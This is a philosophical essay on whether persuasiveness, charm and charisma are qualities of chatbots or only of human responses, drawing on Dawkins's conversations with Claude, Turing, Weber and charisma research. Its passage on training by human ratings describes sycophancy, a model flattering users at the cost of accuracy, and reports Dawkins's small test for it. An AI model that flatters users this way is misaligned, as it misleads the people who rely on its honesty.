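# Can a Machine Be Persuasive or Charismatic, or Do These Qualities Exist Only in the Human Response?

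## The claim, the counterclaim and four senses of possessing a quality

People call a speaker persuasive, charming or charismatic because of the speaker's effect on listeners. Now that chatbots hold long conversations, people apply the same words to machines, but they disagree about whether the words describe the machine or only the user's response. Part of the disagreement is factual and concerns how much a conversation with a chatbot changes people's opinions. The rest is about what it takes for anything, human or not, to have such a quality.

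In *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins (2026) described nearly two days of conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge and got several, including one in the style of the famously bad poet William McGonagall. He pasted in the text of a novel he was writing and found Claude's comments so subtle that he exclaimed, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He named the conversation Claudia. By the end he felt he had gained a friend, and he kept his doubts about its consciousness to himself for fear of hurting its feelings. He wrote that the conversations had convinced him that such systems are at least as competent as any evolved organism.

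It is unclear how much persuasion took place here, or who did it. When Dawkins asked what it is like to be Claude, Claude replied that it did not know whether it had an inner life. Other replies leaned towards saying that it did, and one described every abandoned conversation as a small death. Olson (2026), in *AI's Next Move Is Convincing Us Claude Has Feelings*, understood Dawkins to have come away believing that Claude was conscious. Dawkins's own conclusion is a more guarded, conditional question: if these things are not conscious, what is consciousness for?

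Mishra (2026), in *This View of Life*, called Dawkins's essay the record of someone "allowing themselves to be charmed", though Dawkins does not use the word "charming". Other users have described being charmed. Hill (2025), in *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use ‘I’?*, first noticed how charming ChatGPT could be after handing all her decisions to chatbots for a week. The novelist Mary Gaitskill (2023), in *How a Chatbot Charmed Me*, was "somewhat repelled" when her editor suggested a conversation with one, but she found the conversation touching and enjoyable. The charm might be in the text on the screen, in the system that produced the text, or in the reader.

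One answer is that persuasiveness, charm and charisma exist only in the reader's understanding and response. A saved transcript is a string of characters, none of them charming. The charm comes from the reader, who gets the joke, or hears warmth in a sentence and warms in return. Persuasion seems to work the same way. According to *A Definition of Persuasion*, a textbook chapter from Oklahoma State University, persuaders never change an audience directly, because listeners carry on a silent dialogue with the speaker's ideas and eventually convince themselves. If listeners do this even when the speaker is a person, a machine may have no persuasiveness of its own. Someone who holds this view can accept that the conversation moved Dawkins, but denies that his response is evidence of a quality in Claude.

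The other answer starts from how systems like Claude are made. Claude is a language model, an AI system that engineers train to continue text. In the first stage of training, the model predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous quantity of writing, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it to make the actual continuation a little more probable. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. ThePrint's coverage of the Dawkins affair quoted a comment on the social network X that described Claudia as just picking a likely word, one at a time, which is accurate but incomplete.

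It leaves out the later training. After the first stage, a model will continue text of any sort, and may well answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further to reply in conversation, usually using human ratings. People compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use many such judgements to train a second system, the reward model, to predict how a person would score an answer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the procedure adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. The probability the model assigns to a word therefore depends partly on which answers people preferred.

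The counterclaim rests on that stage. If training favours whatever people approve of, agreeable and convincing outputs will become more common, regardless of what the model understands. The tendency existed before Dawkins typed anything, and it would have been there for the next user too. Some evidence that further training changes a model's manner comes from personality tests that Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave to language models. Communications of the ACM reported that a model with added training in following instructions was more likely to come out as agreeable than one without it. This is only weak support for the counterclaim, because following instructions is not the same as pleasing raters, and a questionnaire score is not a close measure of charm.

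Knowing about the mechanism does not reliably stop it from working. In a second article, three days after the first, Dawkins (2026) wrote that he was aware of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they like to hear at the cost of accuracy or good advice. To test for it, he asked one new Claude whether Donald Trump was the worst president in American history and another whether he was the best. Both listed opinions on either side without choosing. The test was small, and flattery in a first reply differs from flattery after days of friendly talk. When he reported the result to Claudia, with whom he had already joked about Trump, Claudia professed embarrassment at the other two. Dawkins still found it extremely hard not to treat his chatbots as genuine friends.

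### An old denial

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed things that people said a machine would never do, such as have a sense of humour, enjoy strawberries and cream, or "make some one fall in love with it". He remarked that people usually offer no support for such statements, and guessed that they generalise from the machines they have seen, which are ugly and good for one narrow purpose. He also thought that these denials were often the argument from consciousness in disguise. If someone describes a method by which a machine could do one of these things, a doubter will find the method "really rather base" because it is mechanical. The comment about picking a likely word has something of that tone.

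Making someone fall in love with it differs from most other entries on the list because the evidence would appear in a human being. Falling in love is a separate entry. The two are easy to confuse, and the best-known denial of the period concerned only the machine's own responses. In a 1949 lecture quoted in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson held that no mechanism could "be warmed by flattery" or charmed by sex. That could be true even if machines were very successful at flattering and charming people.

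In the comments under *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, several people describe attachments to chatbot characters. One was overwhelmed by romantic feelings for characters on the site Character.ai despite knowing logically that it was "all zeros and ones". These are self-reports, mostly under pseudonyms, and they don't show how common the experience is. But one honest case is enough to refute the claim that a machine will never make someone fall in love. Anyone who still holds that claim has to mean more by "make someone fall in love" than causing it to happen.

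### Persuasion, charm and charisma

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them while they remain free to refuse. This definition excludes threatening or drugging someone. Most textbooks also require intent. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Persuasion* lists five features from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe: successful influence, intent, freedom of choice, communication and a change in mental state. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise distinguishes persuasion from other influence as intentional, free of coercion and symbolic, which usually means it works through language.

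The University of Minnesota's *Persuasion*, another textbook chapter, uses an example to show why intention might matter. You walk through a student lounge, see someone asleep on a couch and decide that you need a nap too. If the sleeper has persuaded you, it is hard to say what wouldn't count as persuasion. But one could reply that the sleeper is not communicating anything, so the requirement of communication already excludes him. The textbooks also disagree about whether persuasion has to succeed. O'Keefe's list requires success, while the Minnesota chapter counts failed attempts because they were intended to persuade.

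Research on machines tends to avoid the question of intention. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), a paper on persuasion among AI agents, notes that definitions often hinge on intention, belief or attitude change, but scores only the outcome. An agent begins with answer *y*<sub>B</sub>, the target is a different answer *y*<sub>A</sub>, and persuasion succeeds when the agent's final answer *ŷ* equals *y*<sub>A</sub>. The persuasion rate is the probability of this outcome, and its formula has no term for the persuader's intention.

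Studies of human listeners (including readers) usually measure the persuasive effect, the average change that a message or conversation causes compared with a control group. Persuasiveness is the standing tendency of a speaker or text to produce such effects in a specified kind of listener under specified conditions. The Dawkins essay is evidence of a change in one man. Showing persuasiveness would require many more listeners and a comparison group that talked to something else or to nobody.

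Charm is the tendency to make people like you and enjoy your company. Charisma is the tendency to make people see you as exceptional and follow you for that reason. A person can be persuasive, charming or charismatic without being the other two. A tax adviser who mumbles through a spreadsheet may convince all his clients, even though none of them enjoy the meeting. A dinner guest can be wonderful company while talking about astrology and not change anyone's opinions. A leader may be cold and even tedious in private, yet thousands follow him because they think he is exceptional, some of them before they have heard him argue for anything.

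Dawkins experienced this kind of split himself. He asked his second chatbot, which he called Claudius, for help with a broken hearing aid. It proposed one test after another and he carried them out, so in a modest way it persuaded him. None of the tests helped, and a human specialist fixed the fault at once, but Dawkins went on thinking of Claudius as a friend.

### Four senses of "possess"

To say that a machine has charm, or that it is persuasive, can mean at least four things:

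- it reliably produces the response in listeners (the effect sense);
- it produces the response as its own intentional act (the intention sense);
- it understands what it is doing when it produces the response (the understanding sense);
- it has the quality even with no audience at all (the no-audience sense).

Experiments bear most directly on the effect sense. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports from earlier work that language models can match human persuaders, depending on content, structure and style. That finding would hold even if the models intended and understood nothing, because it is about their effects.

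Human cases show that a person can possess a quality in one sense but not another. Suppose a man reads a love letter aloud from a phonetic transcription, in a language he does not speak. He means to win his listener and perhaps he does, without knowing which sentence won her over. A therapist may know exactly how a raised eyebrow will affect a certain patient, and one day her eyebrow goes up by accident and has that effect. She has the understanding and gets the effect, but she did not act. A salesman can intend to persuade his customers and understand them well, yet sell nothing all year. The understanding sense also underlies an argument from an online forum that a machine could outdo people at charisma only if it understood their social feelings better than they do.

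The no-audience sense is ambiguous, because "no audience" can mean that nobody is reading now or that nobody could ever read. A letter in a locked drawer has no reader tonight, but it might convince anyone who opened the drawer, so it is persuasive without an audience in a fairly ordinary way. It is much stranger to ask whether the same sheet of paper would be persuasive in a universe where nobody had ever been able to read, or ever would be. People who say that charm "exists only in the response" sometimes have the first case in mind and sometimes the second.

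Much of this dispute is between people who could both be right. Pharyngula's *Oh god…Dawkins said what now?* (2026), a hostile blog post, singles out an exchange in which Dawkins, unable to sleep, got up and told Claudia that he suffers from restless legs. The reply was "I am glad", and a further reply explained that this was because he had come back to the conversation. According to the post, there is no Claudia and nothing was glad; an algorithm had assembled a typical response to a statement of personal difficulty and built a comment "to trigger the user to react". The post bluntly denies feeling and understanding, but it also grants the effect sense in passing, since the counterclaim describes just such a program, one that builds comments which trigger reactions. The counterclaim does not depend on the understanding sense, as its words "whatever it grasps" show. Dawkins slides in the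 other direction, from how well the machine performs to what must be going on inside it.

The two sides do disagree about who deserves credit for the response. Even if people respond warmly to Claude, someone can still insist that the response is the listener's achievement. Turing addressed this objection when he discussed surprise. He had said that machines often surprised him, and he expected a critic to answer that the surprise came from his own creative mental act and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that finding a thing surprising takes such an act whether the thing comes from "a man, a book, a machine or anything else". The same reasoning applies to charm. A human dinner guest's jokes also need a listener who gets them, so the listener's contribution cannot by itself show that machines lack a charm that people have. A defender of the claim can accept this and conclude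 that human charm, too, exists only in the response of others, or can look for something else that the guest has and the machine lacks.

The defender could also point to Serapio-Garcia and colleagues' finding that adding a line such as "I'm a bit shy" to a model's prompt changed its extraversion score. Few people's personalities are so easy to change. Dawkins also influenced how Claudia behaved. When he thought it recited encyclopaedia entries too often, he told it that a human would not do that, so some of the charm he later enjoyed may have come from his own instructions.

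## Persuasiveness as a power that is defined by its audience

People who locate persuasiveness in the listener can put their case as a short argument:

1. To be persuasive is to move listeners.
2. A quality that consists in listeners' responses belongs to the listeners.
3. So no speaker has it, whether human or machine.

Almost everyone in the dispute can accept that persuasive speakers are the ones who move listeners. Someone who could never move anybody would not be persuasive. But the claim that a quality belongs to listeners if it consists in their responses confuses what we have to mention to explain the quality with what has it.

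### Poisons and keys

Any explanation of the word "poisonous" has to mention the illness or death of whatever swallows the poison. Although the illness occurs in the patient, poisonousness is a property of what is in the bottle, which is why pharmacists put the warning label there. Whether something is poisonous also depends on the victim. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that people eat for pleasure. That is a good reason to say "poisonous to dogs", but the poisonousness is still a property of the chocolate, not the dog.

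The chemist Robert Boyle used poisons and keys as examples in *The Origin of Forms and Qualities* (1666). People in his day counted ground glass as a poison. Boyle thought that its hard, sharp fragments cut the gut because the gut is soft, and that the glass had no extra poisonous ingredient. He also imagined the first smith to make a lock and then a key to fit it. Each was only a piece of iron with a certain shape. Once both existed, the key had the power to open the lock, although the smith had added nothing to the key after shaping it. We can't describe that power without mentioning the lock, and the lock is what opens, but someone who is locked out still needs the key.

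In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle places the power to act in the agent and the power to be acted on in the thing it affects. When fire burns oil, for example, the fire has the power to burn and the oil has the power to catch fire. Successful persuasion likewise depends on both a persuasive speaker and a persuadable listener, so the listener's persuadability is no reason to deny that the speaker is persuasive.

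A speaker can be persuasive even though the listener is free to refuse. The listener does differ from a gut or a lock, because she weighs what she hears and her agreement is something she does, while a poisoned man does nothing. That difference matters for who deserves credit or blame when she changes her mind, but it doesn't show that persuasiveness exists only in her response. A job offer can likewise be attractive even though the candidate alone decides whether to take it, and an employer who wants more candidates to accept will improve the offer.

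### Persuasive to whom?

Sarra (2026), in *Legal Persuasion in the Age of AI*, quotes Aristotle's definition of rhetoric as the power to observe "the persuasiveness of which any particular matter admits". On this definition, persuasiveness is in the material, where a skilled speaker can find it. But in the same chapter of the *Rhetoric* (book I, chapter 2), Aristotle says that the persuasive is persuasive to someone, by which he means a kind of person. He explains that rhetoric studies what convinces people of a certain sort, just as medicine studies what is healthy for people of a certain sort rather than for Socrates or Callias in particular. So he treats persuasiveness as a property of the material, but one defined in relation to an audience.

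John Locke gave the classic account of such qualities in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He held that bodies have their size, shape and motion whether or not anyone perceives them. Colours, tastes and smells, which he called secondary qualities, are powers that bodies have to produce sensations in us through the size, shape and motion of their tiny parts. He wrote that fire's power to change the colour or consistency of wax is as much a quality in the fire as its power to make a person feel warmth.

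Locke also wrote that if eyes saw no light and ears heard no sounds, colours and sounds would vanish and only their causes would remain. Someone who thinks that charm exists only in the response could cite that passage in support. Locke's two statements are consistent if "colour" means the power in one and the sensation in the other. "Charm" can likewise mean either a host's tendency to produce a warm feeling in guests or the feeling itself, which certainly ends when the guests go home.

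Philosophers now call such powers dispositions, properties that a thing has because of what it would do under certain conditions. A wine glass in a padded box is fragile even if it never breaks. An exact copy of the glass would be fragile too, wherever you put it, and many philosophers long assumed that all dispositions were like this. Jennifer McKitrick argued in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings. A key has the power to open a certain front door, but it loses that power if a locksmith replaces the lock, even though nobody has touched the key. Weight is another of her examples, because the same object weighs less where gravity is weaker.

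The key had two powers before the lock was changed. It could open any lock of the old pattern, and it keeps that power wherever it goes. It could also open that particular door, but this power depended on the lock in the door, so the key has lost it.

All this suggests a schema for persuasiveness:

*x* is persuasive for audience *A* in conditions *C* if and only if *x* would tend to move members of *A* in *C*.

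Here *x* can be a speaker, a text or a chatbot, and moving people means persuading them without threats or force. "Would" allows a letter to be persuasive even while it is locked in a drawer and nobody is reading it. "Tend" means that members of *A* would generally shift further with *x* than without it, so one convert is not enough and one failure proves little. The shift must also result from what *x* communicates. If a speaker bores his audience into leaving and a leaflet in the foyer wins them over, only the leaflet was persuasive.

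Suppose a water engineer records a twelve-minute talk in favour of raising water charges to replace old pipes. To test it, organisers randomly split eighty retired engineers into two groups of forty. In the group that watches the talk, the number who support higher charges rises from 16 to 28, or 30 percentage points. In the other group, which watches a film about canals, the number rises from 16 to 17, or 2.5 points. The talk's persuasive effect on this audience is therefore 27.5 points. The organisers then repeat the test with eighty tenants from the same town. Support falls from 20 to 18 among the forty who watch the talk and doesn't change among the forty who watch the canal film, so the effect is minus 5 points. A drop of two people could easily be chance, but suppose that larger tests give the same result.

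The recording is identical in both rooms. It is persuasive for retired engineers and slightly counterproductive for tenants, which is no more contradictory than chocolate being poisonous to dogs but not to us. (How much real audiences differ has to be measured.) Suppose this happens because the talk relies on charts of corrosion rates, which the engineers can read at a glance, while the tenants mostly hear that their bills will go up. Then any explanation of the difference has to mention what the two audiences know. But the charts, which are in the talk, are also part of the explanation, since the engineers might not have been persuaded without them.

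Now suppose that all the retired engineers leave town. Like the key after the locksmith's visit, the speaker has not changed, but he can no longer persuade an audience at the town hall. He can still persuade retired engineers wherever they now live, so whether he has lost his persuasiveness depends on which audience is meant.

### Turing's "emotional concept"

Some concepts are response-dependent, meaning that we have to explain them by the responses of a certain kind of subject. In *Rethinking Turing’s test and the philosophical implications*, Diane Proudfoot (2020) takes the standard definition from the philosopher Mark Johnston, who in 1989 described concepts that depend on, or are interdependent with, "concepts of our responses in certain specified conditions". Colour is the usual example. On a simple theory of this type, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal subjects in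 normal conditions. The main task for such a theory is to specify which subjects and conditions are normal.

Proudfoot argues that Turing understood intelligence in this way. Her main evidence is *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, whose last section is titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing wrote that how far we regard an object's behaviour as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the object's properties. If we can explain and predict what it does, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people could therefore judge the same object differently if one of them had found out the rules it follows.

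Turing went on to describe an experiment, an idealised version of one he had done. C, a rather poor chess player, sits in one room and plays against someone in another. The opponent is either A, another poor player, or B, who works out each move by following written rules. B stands in for a computer, because in 1948 a person with rules, pencil and paper was the only readily available programmable machine. Turing thought that C might find it quite difficult to tell which one he was playing. He wrote that playing against such a "paper machine" gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something ...".

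This was the first version of the imitation game. In the better-known version, from Turing's 1950 paper, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. *The Turing Test* (Proudfoot, 2024), an encyclopedia entry, sets out three explanations of why Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about this game. The behaviourist view is that thinking is just behaving as if you think. The inductive view is that success in the game is evidence that the machine has, or at least imitates, the relevant features of a thinking brain. Proudfoot's own view is that the machine thinks if we react to it as a thinking thing in the game.

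Proudfoot's best argument for her view is the design of the game. Turing hides the machine, has it pretend to be human, and counts how often the interrogator goes wrong. These arrangements make more sense if he wanted to find out how the interrogator reacts than if he wanted to test the machine's behaviour, which he could have done by giving it a set of problems. Proudfoot concludes that a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator, in a game with no restriction on topics, in the actual world. The requirement that this happen in the actual world excludes a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation, which is conceivable but far too large to exist. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might do badly in the game.

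Other readers, such as Peter Millican, take "emotional" as a warning about a prejudice that we should guard against when we judge machines. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, answers that Turing did dismiss some objections to machine intelligence as "purely emotional", meaning irrational, but that this is a separate use of the word. If imagining intelligence in a machine were just an error, it would be odd to build a test that the machine passes by getting people to make that error. She also rejects Shlomo Danziger's suggestion that for Turing a machine is intelligent if society comes to see it so. Turing thought it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think.

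Proudfoot (2014) emphasises in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* that Turing took intelligence to depend on the properties of the object as well as on the observer. Quoting his remark to show that a quality belongs to the listeners omits what he said about the object.

The response also has to occur in suitable circumstances. Turing defended machines against the charge that they never surprise us, but he admitted that they often surprised him only because he had calculated in a hurry. Proudfoot takes him to think that surprise is significant when a machine taught from examples does something interesting that its teacher did not anticipate. A similar condition seems right for charm. If the speaking clock moves a man to grateful tears after two nights without sleep, his reaction is better evidence of his exhaustion than of the clock's charm.

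Michael Wheeler, in *Deceptive Appearances* (2020), agrees with Proudfoot that Turing's concept of intelligence was response-dependent but thinks she has the wrong kind of response-dependence in mind. In what he calls the transparency model, having the quality just means producing the response, and there is nothing further to discover. In the reference-fixing model, our responses only pick out a property, which may have a nature of its own. For example, people first picked out water by its look and taste, and chemists later found that it was H<sub>2</sub>O. Wheeler argues that Proudfoot's analysis commits her to the transparency model and that Turing's remarks fit the reference-fixing model better.

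Proudfoot argues that if intelligence is an emotional concept, no inner processing is sufficient for it, so Turing cannot have believed that the right computation is enough for a mind. That conclusion does not follow if our responses merely pick out some inner property, because the property could be computational.

Proudfoot's 2022 article mentions Wheeler's objection in a note and leaves the reply to a later paper, *Intelligence Naturalized, Turing-Style*. Her earlier work contains material for a reply. She quotes Turing's remark in a 1952 radio discussion that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking. This is awkward for Wheeler, because chemists who discovered the structure of water did not stop regarding it as water. But the remark doesn't settle the question, because Turing may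 only have been describing a habit he found silly. He also made fun of people who call a machine's method "base" once they understand it.

Persuasiveness belongs to the speaker or the text on either model, whether the word refers to an underlying property or only to the tendency to move people. The second view, the transparency model, looks more plausible here because it is hard to think of any single property that all persuasive speakers share. One persuades with charts, another with a sad story, and a third by sounding experienced.

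### Does the account suit charm better?

Whatever Turing meant, many people find it hard to believe that intelligence depends on anyone's response. A crow that works out how to open a box has done something intelligent even if nobody is watching. We can also imagine something that seems intelligent to every ordinary observer but isn't, which is why the imaginary machine with a stored reply to everything troubles people. Proudfoot's clause about the actual world stops that machine from being a counterexample, but it doesn't remove the intuition that a thing can seem intelligent without being so.

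Charm is different on both counts. It has no equivalent of the crow's unobserved success, because no one can be charming without someone to charm. And it is hard to imagine someone whom everyone likes and enjoys being with, in all sorts of ordinary situations, but who is not charming. When we call charm superficial or false, we usually mean that the person is selfish or dishonest underneath, and we are warning others because the charm works. Some people would add that real charm needs real feeling, but that is a requirement on the speaker and needs a separate argument.

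Turing's example of two observers supports the same conclusion. When one of them discovers the rules that a machine follows and stops regarding it as intelligent, we want to know whether he has corrected a mistake or made one. But a guest who notices that her host repeats everyone's name and always asks a second question may find him less charming, or may like him just as much. His charm for her may have changed, but there seems to be no further fact that she has got right or wrong.

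Turing's game would still be a poor test of charm. He hid the machine so that interrogators would not penalize it for irrelevant disabilities, such as being unable to "shine in beauty competitions", but looks are relevant to charm. Proudfoot also notes that interrogators in the early Loebner contests, which were based on the game, were extremely suspicious. They were so anxious to avoid the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a person that they preferred to risk mistaking a person for a machine. That suspicion may be useful in judging intelligence, but it would make the interrogators hard to charm.

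Charm and persuasiveness are also easier to define than colour. The simple theory of colour is circular, because it defines a red thing as one that looks red. The corresponding account of persuasiveness avoids this, because persuasive speakers change people's minds and need not *seem* persuasive to anyone. A man may insist that an advertisement is stupid and still buy the toothpaste. Similarly, you can enjoy someone's company for years without ever thinking of them as charming. Charisma is closer to colour, because charismatic people have to be seen as exceptional, and the sociologist Max Weber made their followers' recognition decisive. But none of the three has an obvious "normal subject", as colour does in a person with normal colour vision. It would be arbitrary to choose either the retired engineers or the tenants as the normal audience for a talk about pipes, so it is better to name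 the audience.

### Good reasons that move nobody

Lawyers and philosophers often use "persuasive" in another sense, to mean that an argument's reasons are good. Sarra distinguishes persuasion from persuasiveness. Persuasion, for him, is a psychological effect, and marketing and propaganda are typical attempts to produce it by whatever means work. Persuasiveness is a quality of discourse that depends on how well a case withstands rational objections. An argument that is persuasive in this sense may still fail to persuade a listener who is prejudiced, has no interest in rational discussion or has already made up his mind. We can criticise a listener who rejects a thesis that has survived objections for one that was never exposed to any, because his choice is arbitrary.

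An older word for this quality is cogency, and an argument can have it without moving people. In Vienna in the 1840s, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis had his colleagues wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining women in childbirth, and deaths fell sharply. His figures made a cogent case, but many doctors in his audience remained unpersuaded, probably in part because he was slow to publish. Many advertisements persuade people without being cogent.

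Cogency does not seem to be a special case of the schema with an ideal audience as *A*. A cogent argument may tend to move listeners who know the facts and reason well, but they would accept it because its reasons are good, not the reverse. Ordinary persuasiveness is different because it consists only in the tendency to move the audience.

Audiences still matter in Sarra's account. A legal argument starts from what Aristotle called *endoxa*, opinions held by everyone, most people or the wise, and the speaker needs enough learning to know which of them bear on the case. An argument from a shared legal doctrine has no basis where people don't share the doctrine. But this makes cogency relative to premises and possible objections, not to the audience's feelings, so a judge's prejudice or boredom doesn't make an argument less cogent.

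Sarra thinks advanced AI could now potentially have both qualities. He sees no technical barrier to a system that handles common opinions well after training on professional debates, and he finds it entirely plausible that machines can produce arguments that meet the standards for good ones. This is a judgement about what is possible, not a test result. He cautions that language models still invent things that sound right, and that a system that draws on the most frequent opinions in its training data may encourage conformity. How often an opinion appears is a poor guide to whether it should serve as a premise.

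Cogency gives little support to the view that machines can't have these qualities because the qualities exist only in listeners. It depends less on listeners' reactions than persuasive power does. If a printed argument answers every serious objection, it does so whoever wrote it and whether or not anyone is convinced. One could still say that the cogency belongs to the text and not to the machine that produced it, but then one could also ask whether the cogency of a barrister's brief belongs to her or only to the brief.

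### The same argument applied to orators

Turing pointed out that being surprised takes a mental act of one's own, whether the source is a person or a machine. The same is true of being persuaded. Cicero needed an audience that knew Latin, cared about the Republic and recognised the names he was insulting. If depending on listeners means that a chatbot has no persuasiveness of its own, the same must be true of Cicero.

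One can consistently deny persuasiveness to people as well, but that gives up the contrast between people and machines that made the claim interesting. We would also need a new word for whatever made clients want Cicero to defend them rather than a duller advocate.

A more promising response is to look for a difference between the speakers. Cicero meant to persuade, understood his audience and presumably felt some of the anger he displayed. If persuasiveness or charm requires one of these and a machine lacks it, then the machine is not persuasive or charming. But that argument relies on intention, understanding or feeling, and no longer on the fact that persuasiveness is relative to listeners.

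In the schema, what listeners believe about a speaker is part of conditions *C*, whether the speaker is a human or a machine. Many people may respond less warmly to words once they know that a machine produced them, so a chatbot could be persuasive for an audience that takes it for a person and much less so for the same audience once it is told otherwise. Similarly, a letter that Cicero wrote himself may lose some of its power if a rumour spreads that a machine produced it.

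## Charisma as personal gift, as signal and as attribution

The word "charisma" comes from the Greek for a gift of grace, and early Christians used it for powers that God gave to particular people. Researchers now use the word without reference to God. Some still treat charisma as an exceptional quality of the leader, others identify it with signals that almost anyone can learn to send, and a third group holds that followers confer it on the leader. Each view implies different requirements for a machine to be charismatic.

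### Weber and the duty to recognise

Most later work starts from Max Weber's *Economy and Society* (1922). In the part published in English as *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber defined charisma as "a certain quality of an individual personality". This quality sets a man apart from ordinary people, who treat him "as endowed with supernatural, superhuman, or at least specifically exceptional powers or qualities" and therefore as a leader.

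Weber's definition of charisma begins with a quality in the person and ends with how other people treat him. Weber wrote that only the followers' view of the leader matters. Yet he hesitated over one of his own examples, Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, because Smith might have been a deliberate swindler. If only the followers' view mattered, a successful swindler would be as clear a case as any. Weber set this doubt aside and wrote that sociologists, who must not make value judgements, should treat all his examples the same way as the greatest heroes and saviours.

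Weber's account of authority contains the same tension. The followers' recognition is "decisive for the validity of charisma", but the leader's claim does not rest on it. Weber says that followers have a duty to recognise the gift, and that no prophet has ever thought his gift depended on what the masses thought of him. In China, a drought or a flood could force the emperor to do public penance or even to abdicate. People took the disaster as a sign that he lacked the required virtue, which they did not see as something they gave him.

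These remarks fit together if Weber was describing charisma from two points of view. An observer sees that the leader's authority exists only as long as people believe in it. The believers think they have discovered a quality the leader already had, and their devotion depends on that belief. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's company but thinks its magnetism is her own projection is therefore not a follower in Weber's sense.

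Many sociologists emphasize the observer's role in charisma. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013), a chapter on Weber and his critics, argues that charismatic authority is a status that comes more from followers' recognition than from leaders' magnetism, and that Weber thought so too. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society describes charisma as a relationship, not an attribute of an individual. But relationships also give people attributes, such as being married.

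### Twelve tactics

The organisational psychologist John Antonakis and his colleagues object to definitions that rely on the followers' response. If a charismatic leader is one whom people follow devotedly, her charisma can't explain why they follow her. In *Charisma: An Ill-Defined and Ill-Measured Gift* (2016), they define charisma as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". An observer can look for such signals in a speech before anyone has reacted to it.

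The signals can be listed. *Computational charisma* (2023), a blueprint for charismatic machines by the computer scientist Björn Schuller and colleagues, includes the twelve tactics that Antonakis's group teaches to managers. Nine are verbal:

- metaphors, similes and analogies
- stories and anecdotes
- contrasts
- rhetorical questions
- three-part lists
- expressions of moral conviction
- statements of what the group feels
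- high goals
- confidence that the group can reach them

The other three are an animated voice, facial expressions and gestures.

In eight of ten US presidential races, the winner was the candidate who used the verbal tactics more often. That is suggestive, but tossing a coin for each race would pick at least eight winners about one time in eighteen. *Just Words? Just Speeches?* (2022), by Antonakis and three colleagues, reports better evidence from an experiment with temporary workers who were preparing a charity's fundraising letters. Workers who first heard a speech full of charismatic tactics produced about 17% more than those who heard a standard speech, an effect comparable to that of strong financial incentives.

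A language model can use every tactic in the verbal list, and readers often complain that chatbots use too many contrasts and three-part lists. Counting tactics may therefore be a poor way to measure charisma, since using more of them can make a text more tiresome. Schuller and colleagues similarly say that lively intonation helps a voice only within a range that nobody has defined, and that too much of it sounds distorted.

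Voices have been easier to study than rhetoric because software can measure pitch and loudness directly. In *What Makes a Speaker Charismatic?* (2020), Yang, Huynh and colleagues had 97 online workers rate 20-second clips of 60 speakers, half of them women and none celebrities. The raters found voices more charismatic if they were louder, higher, faster and more varied in pitch. They did not agree closely about charisma, scoring 0.296 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

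Afterwards the raters read out a short pitch for a car-rental app, first in their natural voice and then in a "charismatic" one. In the second reading they spoke louder, at a higher pitch and with more pitch variation. So ordinary people roughly know what this signal is without training, and they can produce much of it on request.

Yang and colleagues also compared the influence of the voice with that of the rater. Features of the voice correlated with charisma scores at 0.32 to 0.57, while the raters' own sex, education and personality correlated with their ratings at no more than 0.20. The two sets of correlations are probably not directly comparable, which weakens the support they give to the view that charisma is in the signal. The voice correlations appear to use the average score of each clip, which removes most of the disagreement between raters, whereas a rater's personality can only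 be compared with her own ratings.

### A gift from the followers

James Meindl gave followers a much larger role. In 1985 he and two colleagues described a "romance of leadership", people's habit of crediting leaders with results that have many causes. He later argued that charisma spreads among followers by social contagion, with little help from the leader. Jay Conger and Rabindra Kanungo (1987) proposed a less radical theory, in which followers attribute charisma to a leader because of what they see the leader do, such as taking personal risks for an unconventional vision. Michael Platow and colleagues (2006) proposed that groups see charisma in whoever best represents them. Their paper's title calls it "a special gift we bestow on you for being representative of us".

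If followers confer charisma, a leader might gain some without doing anything. One way to test this is to compare how people judge the living and the dead. In *Dying for Charisma*, Steffens, Peters and colleagues found that people saw a scientist as more charismatic if they believed he was dead. According to the University of Queensland (2016), the scientist was Richard Din, who died after exposure to the bacteria he had spent his working life studying. That is close to a martyr's death, so how he died may have impressed people more than the fact that he was dead.

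The researchers also studied how often people linked 48 real leaders to charisma before and after their deaths. Pope John Paul II, who died of illness at 84, was almost four times as likely to be described as charismatic after his death, according to the University of Queensland. Yasser Arafat, Hugo Chávez and Muammar Gaddafi were also linked to charisma more often after they died. Thirteen of the 48 were linked to it less often, most notably John Atta Mills of Ghana. Obituary writers use words like "charismatic" freely, so this evidence would be weak without the experiment.

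van Dick, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Attributions of leaders' charisma increase after their death*, replicated the effect and offered an explanation. After a leader's death, people see a closer bond between the leader and the group, and this perceived bond accounts statistically for the rise in charisma. Fink, van Dick and colleagues, in *Death becomes us*, go further and propose that a leader's charisma is not bound to the leader's existence or behaviour.

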